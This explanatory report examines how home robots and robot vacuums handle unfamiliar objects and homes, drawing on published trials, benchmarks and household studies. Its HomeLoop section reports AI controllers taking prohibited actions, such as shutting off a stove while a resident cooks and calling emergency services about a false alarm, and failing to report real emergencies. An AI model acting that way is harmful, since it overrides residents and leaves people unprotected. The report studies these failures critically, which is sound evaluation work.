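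In about half of the 25 remaining failures, the checker accepted a failed attempt as a success. All three failures on doors happened at a kitchen trash cabinet with a hole in its door, which Etukuru and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes classified as open when it was closed. A newer checker would probably accept fewer failed attempts, but it would not help the robot feel when a fabric drawer begins to sag. Etukuru and colleagues describe the robot pulling such drawers all the way out for this reason, and one failure involved the cloth drawer in the test. By this rough count, 4 of the 25 failures (16%, with an interval of 6% to 35%) involved an unusual example of a familiar kind of object.

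The tests excluded doors and drawers with round knobs, because the two-fingered gripper cannot turn a round doorknob. The robot had a 94% success rate on doors with handles. Its rate would be lower across all the doors in an ordinary home, where round knobs are common.

### π0.5 in three new homes

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tackled longer chores in *π0.5*. They work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that builds general-purpose models to control many kinds of robot. The training data included about 400 hours of wheeled two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. Most of the other data came from other robots and from captioned or labelled web images. The household robots supplied 2.4% of the examples in the first training stage.

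π0.5 brings names back in. When someone asks for a chore, the model first writes a short instruction to itself, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates about a second of movement to carry it out. With $o$ for the camera images and the robot's own pose, $\ell$ for the request, $\hat{\ell}$ for the written instruction and $a$ for the movement, the paper splits the model's output as follows:

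$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) \; \pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

The movement depends on the images and the instruction the model writes, but not directly on the original request. If the model writes "spoon" when it should have written "tongs", the arm will reach for the spoon. But the model is not limited to a fixed list of words, and the images still guide the hand.

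Black and colleagues tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials of each task. The robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. They could do these chores in all three homes, with scores similar to those in the company's mock rooms. The model still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open. The arm sometimes blocked the robot's view of a spill it should have been wiping, and the robot sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

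The scores include credit for partial progress, so they don't measure how often a robot finished the whole task. In the drawer task, a robot earns one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. A robot that always completed the first three steps but never closed the drawer would score 75%. The researchers also excluded some trials that they had cancelled because of hardware faults, time limits or other problems, though these would count as failures in a family's kitchen.

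### Familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object

One π0.5 experiment directly compares kinds of object. In two unfamiliar kitchens, the robot faced five objects and had to move a named one into a drawer or sink. The target was always farther away than the other four, so a robot that ignored the request would pick it only about 20% of the time.

The familiar kinds of object included tongs, scissors and a can opener for the drawer, and cups, plates and a cutting board for the sink. The unfamiliar kinds were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and a pair of safety goggles, all for the drawer. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), gives the success rates for the full model and for versions trained without one source of data.

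| Training data | Familiar kinds | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed arms in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, but the two scores cover different tasks, so they don't show that novelty helps. The familiar score averages the drawer and sink tasks, while the unfamiliar score comes only from the drawer task. Plates and cutting boards may be harder to pick up than a pill bottle.

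Comparing rows within a column is safer, because the task stays the same. Removing the web data lowered performance by 20 percentage points on unfamiliar objects and by one point on familiar ones. The robots had never handled a funnel or a lighter, but the web data seem to have given the model some idea of what those words refer to, so the objects were probably not entirely unknown to it. Peanut butter was a similar case for OK-Robot, whose label list did not include it.

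Physical Intelligence's figures show that data from fixed robot arms, which people clamped to surfaces in a wide range of homes, helped more with unfamiliar objects than web data did, although the company says web data helped most. Without the fixed arms' data, success on unfamiliar objects fell by 63 points, and the robot chose the right object only 33% of the time, not far above guessing. Web data helped almost exclusively with unfamiliar kinds of objects, while practice in many homes helped with everything.

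Five kinds of object are a small sample, and the researchers chose them themselves. All five are small, rigid and easy to tell apart. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random from everything the robot's training lacked, and the robot had mastered all five, the result would be compatible with failure on up to 43% of unfamiliar kinds.

Physical Intelligence's later models have somewhat different aims. The company says π\*0.6, from November 2025, is meant to raise success rates and speed through reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through practice and feedback. A post from the following month examines how well robots can learn from videos of people. The newer π0.7 is meant to recombine skills from training, and its developers see early signs that it can, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. That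 ability would help when an unfamiliar object needs only a familiar movement, such as an unusual jar with an ordinary screw lid.

### Do more training homes close the gap?

Physical Intelligence claims that after about 100 training environments, π0.5 approaches the performance of a model that also trained in the test rooms. This is the strongest published claim among these trials that a robot can learn to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on household-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They gave each version the same number of distinct examples, so the improvement came from variety and not simply from more data. Average scores on four chores generally rose with the number of locations, and at 104 the model did about as well as the one with data from the test rooms.

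Etukuru and colleagues found a similar effect in a smaller comparison. They trained robots on equal amounts of data from either many environments or only five or six. With the less varied data, performance dropped by 50% at standing objects upright, a task where the test objects and surfaces varied a lot, but robots trained on either dataset opened doors well. Varied training data seems to matter most when the test conditions also vary.

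Training in more homes was not enough by itself. When Black and colleagues left out the data from other robots and the web, the model trained in 104 locations did much worse, and so did a model trained on the test rooms. "About as well" is also imprecise, because the standard comparison used only 40 trials per model. If each trial were scored as a simple pass or failure, a score of 80% would have an uncertainty interval of 65% to 90%. Partial credit probably narrows that somewhat, but a gap of several points could easily go undetected.

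The larger limitation is what the tests sampled.

| Trial | Lessons in the test home | Where tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajracharya and colleagues | One per task | Two homes | 85% of 60 runs |
| Shafiullah and colleagues | About 24 per task | Ten homes | 81% of 1,090 trials |
| Etukuru and colleagues | None | 25 new settings, five per task | 74% on one attempt, 90% with retries |
| Black and colleagues | None | Three homes and several mock rooms | Partial-credit scores |

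The researchers chose the chores in every one of these trials. The four chores in the π0.5 comparison were all in its training data, and only the rooms and the individual objects were new. The robot therefore closed the gap between new and known rooms on chores it had practised, with mostly familiar kinds of dishes, clothes and bedding. Its skill with unfamiliar kinds of object also rose as locations were added, but more slowly. Black and colleagues suggest that this skill rose because each new home adds new household items to the training data. If so, progress on rare objects depends on how often they appear in the homes that are added, which an average score on common chores does not measure.

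The scoring would also miss some of the mistakes that matter most for safety, because it awards points for completed steps and subtracts none for damage. A robot that broke a vase on its way to the sink could still get full marks for putting the dishes in the sink. π0.5 sends target positions directly to the motors, with no separate collision detection, so how far it stays from an unfamiliar vase depends entirely on what it learned. OK-Robot, by comparison, gives every obstacle the same clearance.

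## Controlled comparisons that separate recognition from other causes

A trial record rarely shows which of several problems caused a failure, so some researchers run controlled comparisons, in which they repeat the same tasks, change one thing, and measure the effect on the success rate. They can replace the detector's output with correct labels or swap a familiar object for a new one.

To measure the effect of correct labels, let $S_d$ be the success rate with a real detector and $S_p$ the rate with perfect labels. The share of failures that correct labels would have prevented is

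$$\frac{S_p - S_d}{1 - S_d}$$

This assumes that correct labels never turn a success into a failure. The experiment is easiest in simulation, because the software that draws a room can also label the object each pixel belongs to.

### Perfect labels in HomeRobot's simulated homes

HomeRobot tasks are requests such as "move the cup from the chair to the table". The robot has no map of the home, but the request names the kind of furniture the object starts on. Yenamandra and colleagues wrote one control program with hand-made rules, trained another by reinforcement learning, and also tried mixtures of the two. They ran each with perfect labels from the simulator and then with labels from Detic, an open-vocabulary detector from 2022.

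The best program completed 14.8% of its tasks with perfect labels. With Detic, none completed more than 0.6%. The fully learned program, which did best with perfect labels, got this far in each case:

| Stage completed | Perfect labels | Detic |
|---|---|---|
| Found the object | 66.6% | 21.7% |
| Picked it up | 61.1% | 10.2% |
| Found the destination | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Put it down there | 14.8% | 0.4% |

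For this program, switching from perfect labels to Detic reduced the number of successful tasks by about 97%. But 85% of the tasks failed even with perfect labels, so by the formula above, correct labels would have prevented only about 14% of the failures with Detic. Grouping failures by the stage where they happened gives a different result, since 79% of the failed runs with Detic ended before the robot had found the object.

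The 14% is low mainly because the robot often failed to put objects down successfully. With perfect labels it reached the destination about half the time, but completed the placement in only 29% of those cases. A placement counted only if the object stayed still on the surface and the robot hit nothing while placing it. If placing had always worked, the success rates would have been 50.9% with perfect labels and 6.2% with the detector's, and correct labels would have prevented about 48% of the failures. The share of failures caused by poor recognition can therefore rise as other parts of the robot improve, even if the detector stays the same.

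The comparison measures more than the effect of unfamiliar objects. The perfect labels covered furniture as well as the requested object, so they corrected every kind of recognition error. They were also better than any real detector could be, presumably identifying a distant cup from a few pixels. The learned skills had trained only with perfect labels, so Detic's output was new to them. This mismatch can't explain the whole drop, because the program with hand-made rules, which had no training, also fell from 5.1% to 0.4%.

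### Familiar and unfamiliar categories in the same simulation

Yenamandra and colleagues also split the results by whether the object's category had appeared in the robot's training data. With perfect labels, the learned program completed 15.7% of tasks with familiar categories and 14.4% with unfamiliar ones. With Detic, it found the object in 21.5% of tasks with familiar categories and 20.7% with unfamiliar ones.

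Recognition errors greatly reduced performance here, but unfamiliar categories seem to have added almost nothing to the loss. The researchers attribute this to the ready-made detector, Detic. It had learned from its own large collection of images, so a category that was new to the robot was not necessarily new to the detector. Detic missed many objects in both familiar and unfamiliar categories. OK-Robot likewise missed objects with and without a label about equally often.

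Small differences in this breakdown are weak evidence. With Detic, the hand-made rules found 22.2% of familiar and 21.1% of unfamiliar categories, but 28.7% overall. An overall rate cannot be higher than both of the rates it combines, so the figures must come from somewhat different sets of tasks.

### Twenty runs in a real apartment

The researchers also ran both programs in a three-room test apartment, 20 times each, with Detic as the detector. They used eight kinds of object, five of them familiar from training. The learned program completed 4 of its 20 runs (20%, 95% interval 8% to 42%), and the program with hand-made rules completed 3.

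A physical robot has no simulator to supply perfect labels, so these runs only show where each attempt stopped. Of the learned program's 16 failures, 6 came before it found the object, 5 at the pickup, 3 while it looked for the destination and 2 while it put the object down. The search for the object accounts for 38% of failures, close to OK-Robot's 37%, but with so few failures the match may be a coincidence. Yenamandra and colleagues say Detic's misclassifications caused many failures in the apartment but give no count. They also mention many failures from near-collisions.

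The real apartment was much smaller than the simulated homes, and the robot only had to come within a metre of the object to count as having found it. In simulation, it had to come within 10 cm of a preset viewpoint. Because of these differences, the 20% figure does not show that real homes are easier than simulated ones.

### The 2023 challenge

The benchmark then became a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that 61 teams entered the simulated stage. The final test had 250 tasks with object categories and homes that the organizers had kept out of the public data. The organizers' better baseline completed 0.8% of the tasks, and only seven teams beat it. The winner, UniTeam, completed 10.8%, and the runner-up 3.2%.

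UniTeam still used Detic. Its members changed what the robot did with Detic's answers and how it recovered from mistakes:

- The baseline had applied one confidence threshold to everything, which caused it to overlook many small objects. UniTeam set a low threshold for objects and a high one for destinations.
- The baseline drove to the nearest thing that looked like the destination. UniTeam's robot chose the most probable reachable one.
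- After a failed pickup, the robot turned left and right to look for the object, and resumed its search if necessary.
- When it bumped into something, it marked the spot on its map, so it stopped repeating the same move.

This is roughly the reverse of the perfect-label experiment, since the detector stayed the same while much of the rest changed. The gain was similar, although the two results come from different sets of tasks. UniTeam reached 10.8%, and the baseline programs reached 14.8% with perfect labels.

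The organizers nevertheless concluded that perception was still the main bottleneck. Many teams told them that detecting previously unseen objects was the hardest part, and every team had spent time working around its detector's weaknesses. The teams knew their systems well, but the organizers did not publish a count of failures by cause. Some of the worst errors also came in identifying the destination, which was ordinary furniture, such as a table or chair, from a category that had appeared in training. UniTeam found that Detic often identified the wrong thing as the destination with very high confidence, so raising the confidence threshold could not remove all of these mistakes.

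In one simulated scene, Detic classified the floor as a table, and without a correction the robot would have put a knife on the floor. The baseline gave Detic a list of 21 kinds of furniture plus the name of the requested object. "Floor" is not on that list, and UniTeam's robot probably used the same list. If so, the floor was out of vocabulary even though every home has one. UniTeam solved the problem by using the depth sensor to discard any supposed furniture at floor level, without improving recognition.

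In the physical stage, the top three teams each got only three runs in one controlled apartment, with a plastic cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon. UniTeam's 33% success rate, the figure that OK-Robot's 58.5% improved on, is therefore one success in three runs, and the other two teams had none. The organizers' learned baseline succeeded twice, although it had completed 0% of the tasks in the simulated final. Yenamandra and colleagues take UniTeam's success as a sign that simulation predicted real performance. The baseline's result suggests the opposite, and three runs per entry are too few to settle the question.

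The robots also hit furniture. Under the published rules, any collision would fail a run, but in practice the organizers stopped a run only at the third collision, so a robot could have collided twice and still scored a success.

### A new shirt or a new position

Detic is now badly out of date, so HomeRobot's percentages are weak evidence about current robots. A more recent experiment changed the objects themselves rather than their labels. In *R2-WAM*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot two jobs, folding a shirt and clearing bottles and caps off a table into a bin. They independently varied whether the robot had trained with those objects and whether the objects lay where they had during training. Each model had 20 trials in each of the four resulting conditions, and the researchers fixed the list of arrangements before testing began.

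One of the five models was π0.5, which did chores in three unfamiliar homes in its developers' tests. Here the researchers trained it further on their own demonstrations, including almost 29 hours of shirt folding. The table compares it with R²-WAM, the researchers' system.

| Condition | π0.5, shirts | π0.5, table | R²-WAM, shirts | R²-WAM, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object and position | 65% | 70% | 90% | 85% |
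| New position only | 35% | 45% | 90% | 75% |
| New object only | 50% | 60% | 85% | 75% |
| New object and position | 35% | 40% | 85% | 70% |

For π0.5, moving a familiar shirt to a new position lowered success by 30 percentage points, while using a new shirt in a familiar position lowered it by 15. When the position was already new, a new shirt made no further difference. However, the first two conditions differ by only three successful trials, and the 95% intervals for their success rates overlap (18% to 57% for the new position, 30% to 70% for the new shirt).

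Combining all five models and both jobs gives 160 trials per condition, excluding the shirt trials of two models that never folded a shirt under any condition. The robots succeeded in 100 trials with familiar objects and positions, 82 with new objects, 71 with new positions and 61 with both. A new position clearly made the jobs harder. A new object probably did too, but the evidence is weaker, and the difference between the results for new objects and new positions could easily be chance.

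It makes sense that position matters this much for robots that learn from demonstrations. If a shirt lies 20 cm to the left, the robot has to change every movement, but it can often fold a shirt of another colour with the same movements. A familiar shirt in an unusual place is a mild example of an unanticipated situation, and it seems to have been at least as hard for most of these models as a new shirt.

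"New" has a narrow meaning in this experiment. The researchers trained the robot with two shirts and tested it with three others. The new items for the table were three bottles, a cap and a bin. All belong to familiar kinds, so none would count as out-of-vocabulary under HomeRobot's definition. The results also depend on the particular items chosen, and repeating the trials with the same three shirts doesn't show how well the robot would handle a fourth. A heavy jumper or a baby's vest might have been much harder.

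R²-WAM lost only 5 points on new shirts and nothing on new positions, after training on the same demonstrations. It is one of a family of models that learn to predict both the robot's movements and a short video of what will happen. Xu and colleagues first corrected the video predictions against recordings of real demonstrations. They then had the model propose its own movements, predicted the outcome of each, and trained it to avoid those that made clearly less progress than a human demonstration. This extra training used no new shirts and no further robot trials. If the result holds up, better training can make a robot less sensitive to new objects without showing it more of them. But the researchers were testing their own method against models they had trained themselves, and the existing system they adapted failed all 80 of its shirt trials.

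### Correct labels and the wrong response

A robot can also recognize every object and still misjudge the situation. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated house with residents, networked devices and a wheeled humanoid robot. A model that processes text and images controls the robot and the devices. Several of the 20 tasks begin with the same alert but require different responses. When the smoke alarm sounds, for example, a pan may be overheating or already on fire, the sensor may be faulty, or a resident may just be frying food.

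The object labels come from the simulator's own records, so mislabelled objects can't explain the failures. An object gets a label only if it is large enough in the image, well enough lit and at least 30% visible. The labels do not include fire, smoke or water, so the model has to detect those in the images.

The researchers ran six models on every task twice. The models failed 122 of the 240 runs. In 42 of these, the model did something the task prohibited, such as calling emergency services about a false alarm. In 16, it failed to intervene when it should have. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score and passed 12 of the 20 tasks each time. When the smoke alarm sounded, it switched off the stove within 0.6 seconds of simulated time, before looking at any images, both when a pan was on fire and when a resident was cooking. In the cooking case, it identified the resident about 15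 seconds later, so a better detector would not have prevented the mistake.

ElMallah and colleagues also removed the images and left the models with correct labels for objects and people's postures. Astra then passed 9 tasks instead of 12, and Google's Gemma 4 31B passed 8 instead of 11, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there was only one run per task. Even correct labels can leave out information a model needs. For example, Astra called emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed. The labels indicated that the person was lying down, but not what the person was lying on.

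### The same tasks in ten more homes

Nearly all of these runs took place in one house that the researchers designed by hand. They then tested Gemma in ten other simulated homes based on the floor plans of real Swiss apartments. Some tasks did not suit every home, so the researchers used only the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program with full knowledge of the simulation could complete.

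Gemma passed 73 of the 174 combinations (42.0%). If it had done as well on each task as it did in the main house, it would have passed 105 (60.3%). Based on its main-house results, it should have passed 40 of the combinations it failed and failed 8 of those it passed. The whole decline came from two groups of tasks. Success fell from 70.6% to 47.1% in responding to household hazards, and from 66.7% to 40.0% in fetching or moving things for residents.

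Gemma also took prohibited actions in 15 of these runs, compared with none in the main house. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tried that task. In the main house, it left the cooking alone both times, but it switched off the stove in a further run in which the researchers showed it what each action cost.

These results measure how much the same model's behaviour varies from one home to another. They do not measure the effect of leaving a familiar home, because Gemma had not trained in the main house either. The variation between homes may be the more worrying of the two for safety testing, because someone who had checked the cooking task only in the main house would have seen two clean runs and had no reason to expect trouble elsewhere. The task involved a familiar stove, pan and resident, and cooking often sets off smoke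 alarms.

The failure rate is a poor measure of harm because the scoring counts an interrupted dinner and a missed fire as equal failures. Gemma's main weakness in the original house was failing to report emergencies, the more dangerous kind of failure. Across all its runs there, it made only one of the 20 emergency calls it should have made.

### What simulated and laboratory tests leave out

Simulators usually skip some of the hardest physical work. In HomeRobot's simulation, an object jumps into the gripper once the robot gets close enough and triggers a grasp. When the researchers tried a stricter rule, the arm reached the object 79% of the time but reached it without a collision only 47% of the time. HomeLoop's robots must reach a marked grasp point, but the simulation doesn't model forces as they move. Simulated time also stops while the model computes a response. Gemma typically took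 about 17 seconds of real time to respond to a hazard, and some other models took longer.

Simulated homes also contain only what their designers put in them. HomeRobot places 15 to 20 objects on every 10 square metres of furniture surface and draws them from a fixed collection. In HomeLoop, people cook, sleep, watch television or fall over, but they do only what the designers programmed. Such tests can include situations that are new to the robot, but not situations that nobody thought of, which are the ones a designer most needs to know about. Laboratory trials are less restricted because real cloth and real light behave in ways no one has to program, but researchers still choose which shirts to use.

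The researchers also decide how often something new appears, so none of these experiments can provide an encounter rate. In R²-WAM's tests, half of the trials involved a new object by design. The average cost of new objects in use depends on their actual share $u$ of the objects a robot handles:

$$\text{loss in success rate} = u \,(s_{\text{familiar}} - s_{\text{new}})$$

where $s_{\text{familiar}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the success rates with each sort of object. A controlled comparison measures the difference in brackets. For π0.5 and shirts in familiar positions, that was 15 points. If three in ten of the shirts in a household's laundry were new to the robot, its overall success rate would fall by 4.5 points. If one in twenty were new, the fall would be less than one point. Only observations from ordinary homes can show which value of $u$ is realistic.

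## What robot vacuum cleaners show after years in ordinary homes

Robot vacuum cleaners have spent far more time in ordinary homes than any other kind of home robot. iRobot, the American company that makes the Roomba, claims to have sold 6 million of them between 2002 and 2010, according to Vaussard, Fink and colleagues in *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem*. These robots encounter whatever people and pets have left on the floor, often every day for years, rather than objects selected by researchers.

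Robot vacuums have spent years in ordinary homes, so in principle they are the best available source for estimating how often home robots meet things they were not built to recognize. But very little of this experience has been published as counts. Reviewers test whether the robots avoid a few standard obstacles. Household studies describe how people and robots got along, but not how often a robot met something it could not handle.

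### How a vacuum avoids things it cannot name

The oldest way for a robot vacuum to detect an obstacle is by bumping into it. A heavy object pushes in the robot's movable front bumper, which triggers a switch. A sock is too light to do this, so the robot drives over it and may suck it into the brush.

Newer robots also measure distance. According to Lanctot's *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* (2025), the review site RTINGS.com's guide to its methods, some use infrared proximity sensors that detect large objects at close range. Others use lidar, which times the reflection of a laser pulse, or structured light, which shines infrared light on the area ahead and uses the reflections to determine the shape of objects. High-end models often combine several of these with a camera, and some carry a lamp because cameras work poorly in the dark.

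The camera lets the robot recognize obstacles as well as detect them. A distance sensor may detect something a few centimetres high, and a trained model then classifies it so the robot can decide how much room to leave. The robot needs to stay well away from pet waste because even a light touch can spread it, but it can safely pass close to a shoe. Lanctot points out that if the robot gave everything as much room as pet waste, it would leave large areas of the floor uncleaned.

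A vacuum can therefore avoid an object that is not on its list, as long as the distance sensor detects it. Roborock's product page for the Saros 10R captions one picture "Wire" and another, of a small object, just "Obstacle", so the robot probably has a general category for things it cannot identify. Like OK-Robot's fixed clearance, this approach does not help with objects that barely rise above the floor, such as cables, or with objects that need more than the usual distance.

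Robots that drive well can also avoid collisions without recognizing the objects around them. Vaussard and colleagues put an accelerometer in a weighted dustbin and counted how often seven robots hit it while cleaning a mock apartment. The robots detected obstacles mainly with infrared, ultrasound or laser sensors, so none had to identify the dustbin. The robot with the fewest hits per hour slowed down as it approached an obstacle, while others kept their speed until they touched it.

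### Longer lists of recognizable objects

iRobot launched the Roomba j7+ in 2021 and advertised two hazards by name. iRobot said the robot would recognize and avoid cords and pet waste. In its *Pet Owner Official Promise*, the company offered to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid pet waste. According to Witt Denmark's *iRobot introduces P.O.O.P. Pet Owner Official Promise*, the Danish distributor's announcement, the offer lasted one year and covered only solid waste from dogs and cats. It also covered only the robot, so a ruined carpet remained the owner's problem.

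By 2025, Roborock advertised that the Saros 10R could recognize 108 types of object. Its successor, the Saros 20, has a longer list, with more than 300 types according to Android Authority but more than 200 according to Tech Edition's *Roborock unveils Saros 20 robot vacuum at CES 2026 with advanced mobility*. Cheaper robots may have no such list. RTINGS.com's *Roborock Q7 M5 Robot Vacuum Review* (2026) describes a new budget model that maps rooms with lidar but has no obstacle recognition.

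A count of types says little about how much of the clutter on a real floor the robot will recognize. That depends on how common each type is and how reliably the robot recognizes it. If $p_k$ is the share of all obstacles that belong to type $k$, $d_k$ is the chance that the robot recognizes an obstacle of that type, and $L$ is the list, then

$$\text{share recognized} = \sum_{k \in L} p_k \, d_k$$

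The share of obstacles a robot vacuum recognizes depends on how common each type of object is and how reliably the robot recognizes it, but the advertised number gives only the count of types. As an invented example, suppose five types, such as cables, socks and shoes, make up 70% of the obstacles on people's floors, and a robot recognizes them 90% of the time. It then recognizes 63% of all obstacles. Adding 100 rarer types that together make up another 10% raises this to 72%, if the robot recognizes those equally well. But if its recognition of the original five types drops from 90% to 70% on carpet, it loses 14 percentage points, more than the 9 it gained from the 100 new types.

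Readers also can't tell from the number what counts as a type. A phone charger and an extension cord could be two types or one, which may partly explain why the figures for the Saros 20 differ.

Robots may also recognize fewer objects when they have to do more than steer around them. Roborock's Saros Z70 is essentially a Saros 10R with an arm for picking things up. *Roborock Saros Z70 Robot Vacuum Review* (RTINGS.com, 2025) reports that the arm could recognize very few objects, especially on carpet, and sometimes failed to pick up the ones it did recognize. A robot can steer around a slipper with only a rough estimate of its position, but to pick it up, the robot must also determine that the slipper is safe to lift and where to grip it.

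### Tests with the same few objects

RTINGS.com tests obstacle avoidance with nine obstacles in a room where carpet covers half the floor. The bare half has a pair of shoes, a sock, an extension cord, a steel pet bowl and a pile of fake pet waste. The carpeted half has another pair of shoes, another sock, a USB cable with its charger and a second pile of fake waste. The layout is the same for every robot. The testers record whether the robot avoids each object and whether a person has to intervene, and they count any contact with the fake waste as an intervention. They film three runs and score the worst one.

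This rule is strict, but each score still depends on very few objects. The carpet has four, counting a pair of shoes as one, and a robot that hits one and needs rescuing loses a tenth of its total score. Three runs are also too few to show that a robot is safe around pets. A robot that touched one pile in ten, at random, would have a 53% chance of avoiding both piles in all three runs.

Vacuum Wars, another review site, uses 24 objects. It runs four tests with three categories of object each, then puts all the objects together in what it calls a torture test. Robots earn a point for each object they avoid. Even if a robot avoided all 24, the 95% Wilson interval would include failure rates of up to 14% on similar objects. The testers also set every robot to its maximum sensitivity. An owner who wants the robot to clean closer to furniture might choose a lower setting and get more collisions.

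The Saros 10R had the best obstacle avoidance that Vacuum Wars had found by mid-2025. It scored 5.00, against an average of 3.44 for the robots the site had tested. The site buys every robot it tests but may earn a commission when readers buy through its links, as it discloses in *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026*.

The Saros 20 was worse at avoiding obstacles than the 10R in RTINGS.com's tests, even though the list of objects it is advertised as recognizing is about two or three times as long. *Roborock Saros 10R vs Saros 20* reports that the 10R consistently avoided pet waste and coped better with carpet. According to the *Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review*, the newer robot avoids obstacles reasonably well on hard floors but often needs a person to step in on carpet. The testers also considered it too unreliable around pet waste to run unsupervised in a home where accidents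 happen. RTINGS.com used slightly different versions of its method for the two robots, which might explain part of the gap.

A longer list of recognizable objects would probably not solve the Saros 20's problem with carpet. Three of the four obstacles on the carpet also lie on the bare floor. A sock is the same kind of object in both places, but its thin fabric is harder to tell apart from carpet fibres. Pet waste is also a known hazard, since iRobot was already advertising in 2021 that its robots avoided it.

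The Roomba j7+ still scored 8.4 out of 10 for obstacle handling after RTINGS.com retested it in July 2025 (*iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review*, 2021). The score appears to cover other skills too, such as getting under low furniture, so it doesn't mean the robot avoided 84% of the obstacles in its way.

Reviewers keep testing robot vacuums on the same kinds of object. In *How We Test Robot Vacuums*, Modern Castle lists a mug, a shoe, a cord and fake pet waste, and TechGearLab uses fake pet waste in two sizes. These objects cause owners a lot of trouble, which makes them sensible tests but also leads manufacturers to train their robots on them. Manufacturers have another reason to do so when reviewers publish their obstacle courses in advance. The tests therefore mostly measure how well a robot handles familiar hazards. A reviewer could also test how it handles unfamiliar ones by adding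 a few unannounced objects and changing them for each robot, much as HomeRobot excludes some object categories from training.

### How households made room for the robot

In 2011, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues gave Roombas to nine Swiss households and followed them for about six months (*Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, 2013). These early models did not recognize objects. The researchers visited each home up to five times, interviewed the residents and asked them to keep cleaning diaries.

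In the first few days, one man who lived alone often came home to find the robot stuck. Each time, he worked out what had stopped it and fixed the problem. After a week, he considered his flat "Roomba-safe". Throughout the study, he put the coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs out of the way before running the robot.

Other households made similar changes. A family with four children bought covers for the cables of their television and games console. A 71-year-old woman had kept stacks of magazines in her living room for more than two years, but moved them after the robot repeatedly bumped into one. People put away toys and decorations, and moved furniture so that the robot could get through. Some had picked up cables, or even a sheet of paper, before they first switched the robot on.

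People also kept the robot away from places where they expected trouble. Only 2% of the recorded Roomba sessions took place in a bathroom, compared with 35% of the sessions with an ordinary vacuum cleaner, because people worried that wet spots would damage the robot. The woman with the magazines kept it off her Persian carpets because she feared it would mark them. About a third of the 141 sessions with a recorded length lasted 15 minutes or less, because people tended to stop the robot before it finished.

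The robots met some unanticipated situations that no list of objects would have covered. Children built mazes for the robots, gave their stuffed animals rides on them and had one race a baby who was learning to crawl. One dog tried to bite a robot.

Fink and colleagues did not count stoppages. They decided against automatic logging and extensive filming because they thought these would make the setting unnatural. The diaries recorded who cleaned, where, when and for how long, but not how often someone had to rescue the robot. Vaussard and colleagues describe a user study in the same nine homes, so it is not a second sample.

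Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed 379 Roomba owners, mostly in the United States, for *Housewives or Technophiles?*, asking why they bought the robot, how they cleaned and what else they did with it. The number of households that cleaned daily rose from 22 to 37 with the robot, while the number that cleaned once a month or less fell from 46 to 22. More frequent cleaning gives a robot more chances to meet something unfamiliar, so encounters that are rare per run can still be frequent over a year. More than 90% of the answers came through a notice on Craigslist, a classified-ad site, and enthusiastic owners were probably more likely to respond.

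No later study appears to have published logs of stoppages and rescues from ordinary homes.

### Why records from homes would understate the problem

Even a complete log would be hard to interpret, because owners change what the robot meets. Suppose a living-room floor usually has ten loose objects, three of which the robot does not recognize. If the owner learns to pick up those three before every run, the robot's rate of encounters with unknown objects falls to zero, although the household still owns the same things. Nobody records what the robot would have met if the owner had not tidied. Liu and colleagues also tidied rooms for OK-Robot, but they reported the results from before and after separately.

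Owners who give up also distort the figures. By the end of the Swiss study, two of the nine households had stopped using their robots, four used them occasionally and only three had made them part of their routine. Fink and colleagues give several reasons for this, including noise and disappointing cleaning, but getting stuck was among the frustrations. Homes where the robot rarely runs contribute little to an average over all runs. If the robot in home $i$ makes $n_i$ runs and gets stuck in a fraction $s_i$ of them, the rate for the whole fleet is

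$$\text{fleet rate} = \frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

A fleet's overall rate of getting stuck can understate what a new buyer should expect, because owners whose robots often get stuck may stop using them. In a hypothetical fleet of ten robots, each in a different home, five get stuck on 5% of their runs, and their owners run them once a day for 180 days. The other five get stuck on half of their runs, and their owners give up after ten runs. The fleet gets stuck on 70 of its 950 runs, or about 7%. But the average of the ten homes' rates is 27.5%, which is what a buyer should expect before knowing which kind of home they have.

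The first week in each home would therefore be the most informative part of a log. The man with the Roomba-safe flat had most of his trouble in his first week, so a log that began in the second month would not have included it. Even a log that covered the first week would be incomplete, because some people tidy before they switch the robot on.

### What manufacturers could count

Manufacturers can collect this information much more easily than researchers. Consumer Reports notes that the j7's front camera photographs obstacles for the owner to review, which helps the robot "learn". The Robot Report describes owners as part of iRobot's training process, teaching each robot about obstacles unique to their home. Manufacturers could combine the owners' answers with running hours to estimate a rough encounter rate, though it would leave out objects that the camera failed to notice or whose photographs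 the owner ignored.

No manufacturer appears to publish how often its robots, across all the homes they are in, meet obstacles they don't recognize. iRobot's launch announcement for the j7+, its page about the promise to replace robots that fail to avoid pet waste, and Roborock's product page for the Saros 10R all advertise what the robots can recognize. iRobot presumably has a count of claims made under the replacement promise. Dividing that count by the number of robots covered would give a minimum for the share that failed to avoid pet waste, since some owners surely cleaned up the mess without making a claim.

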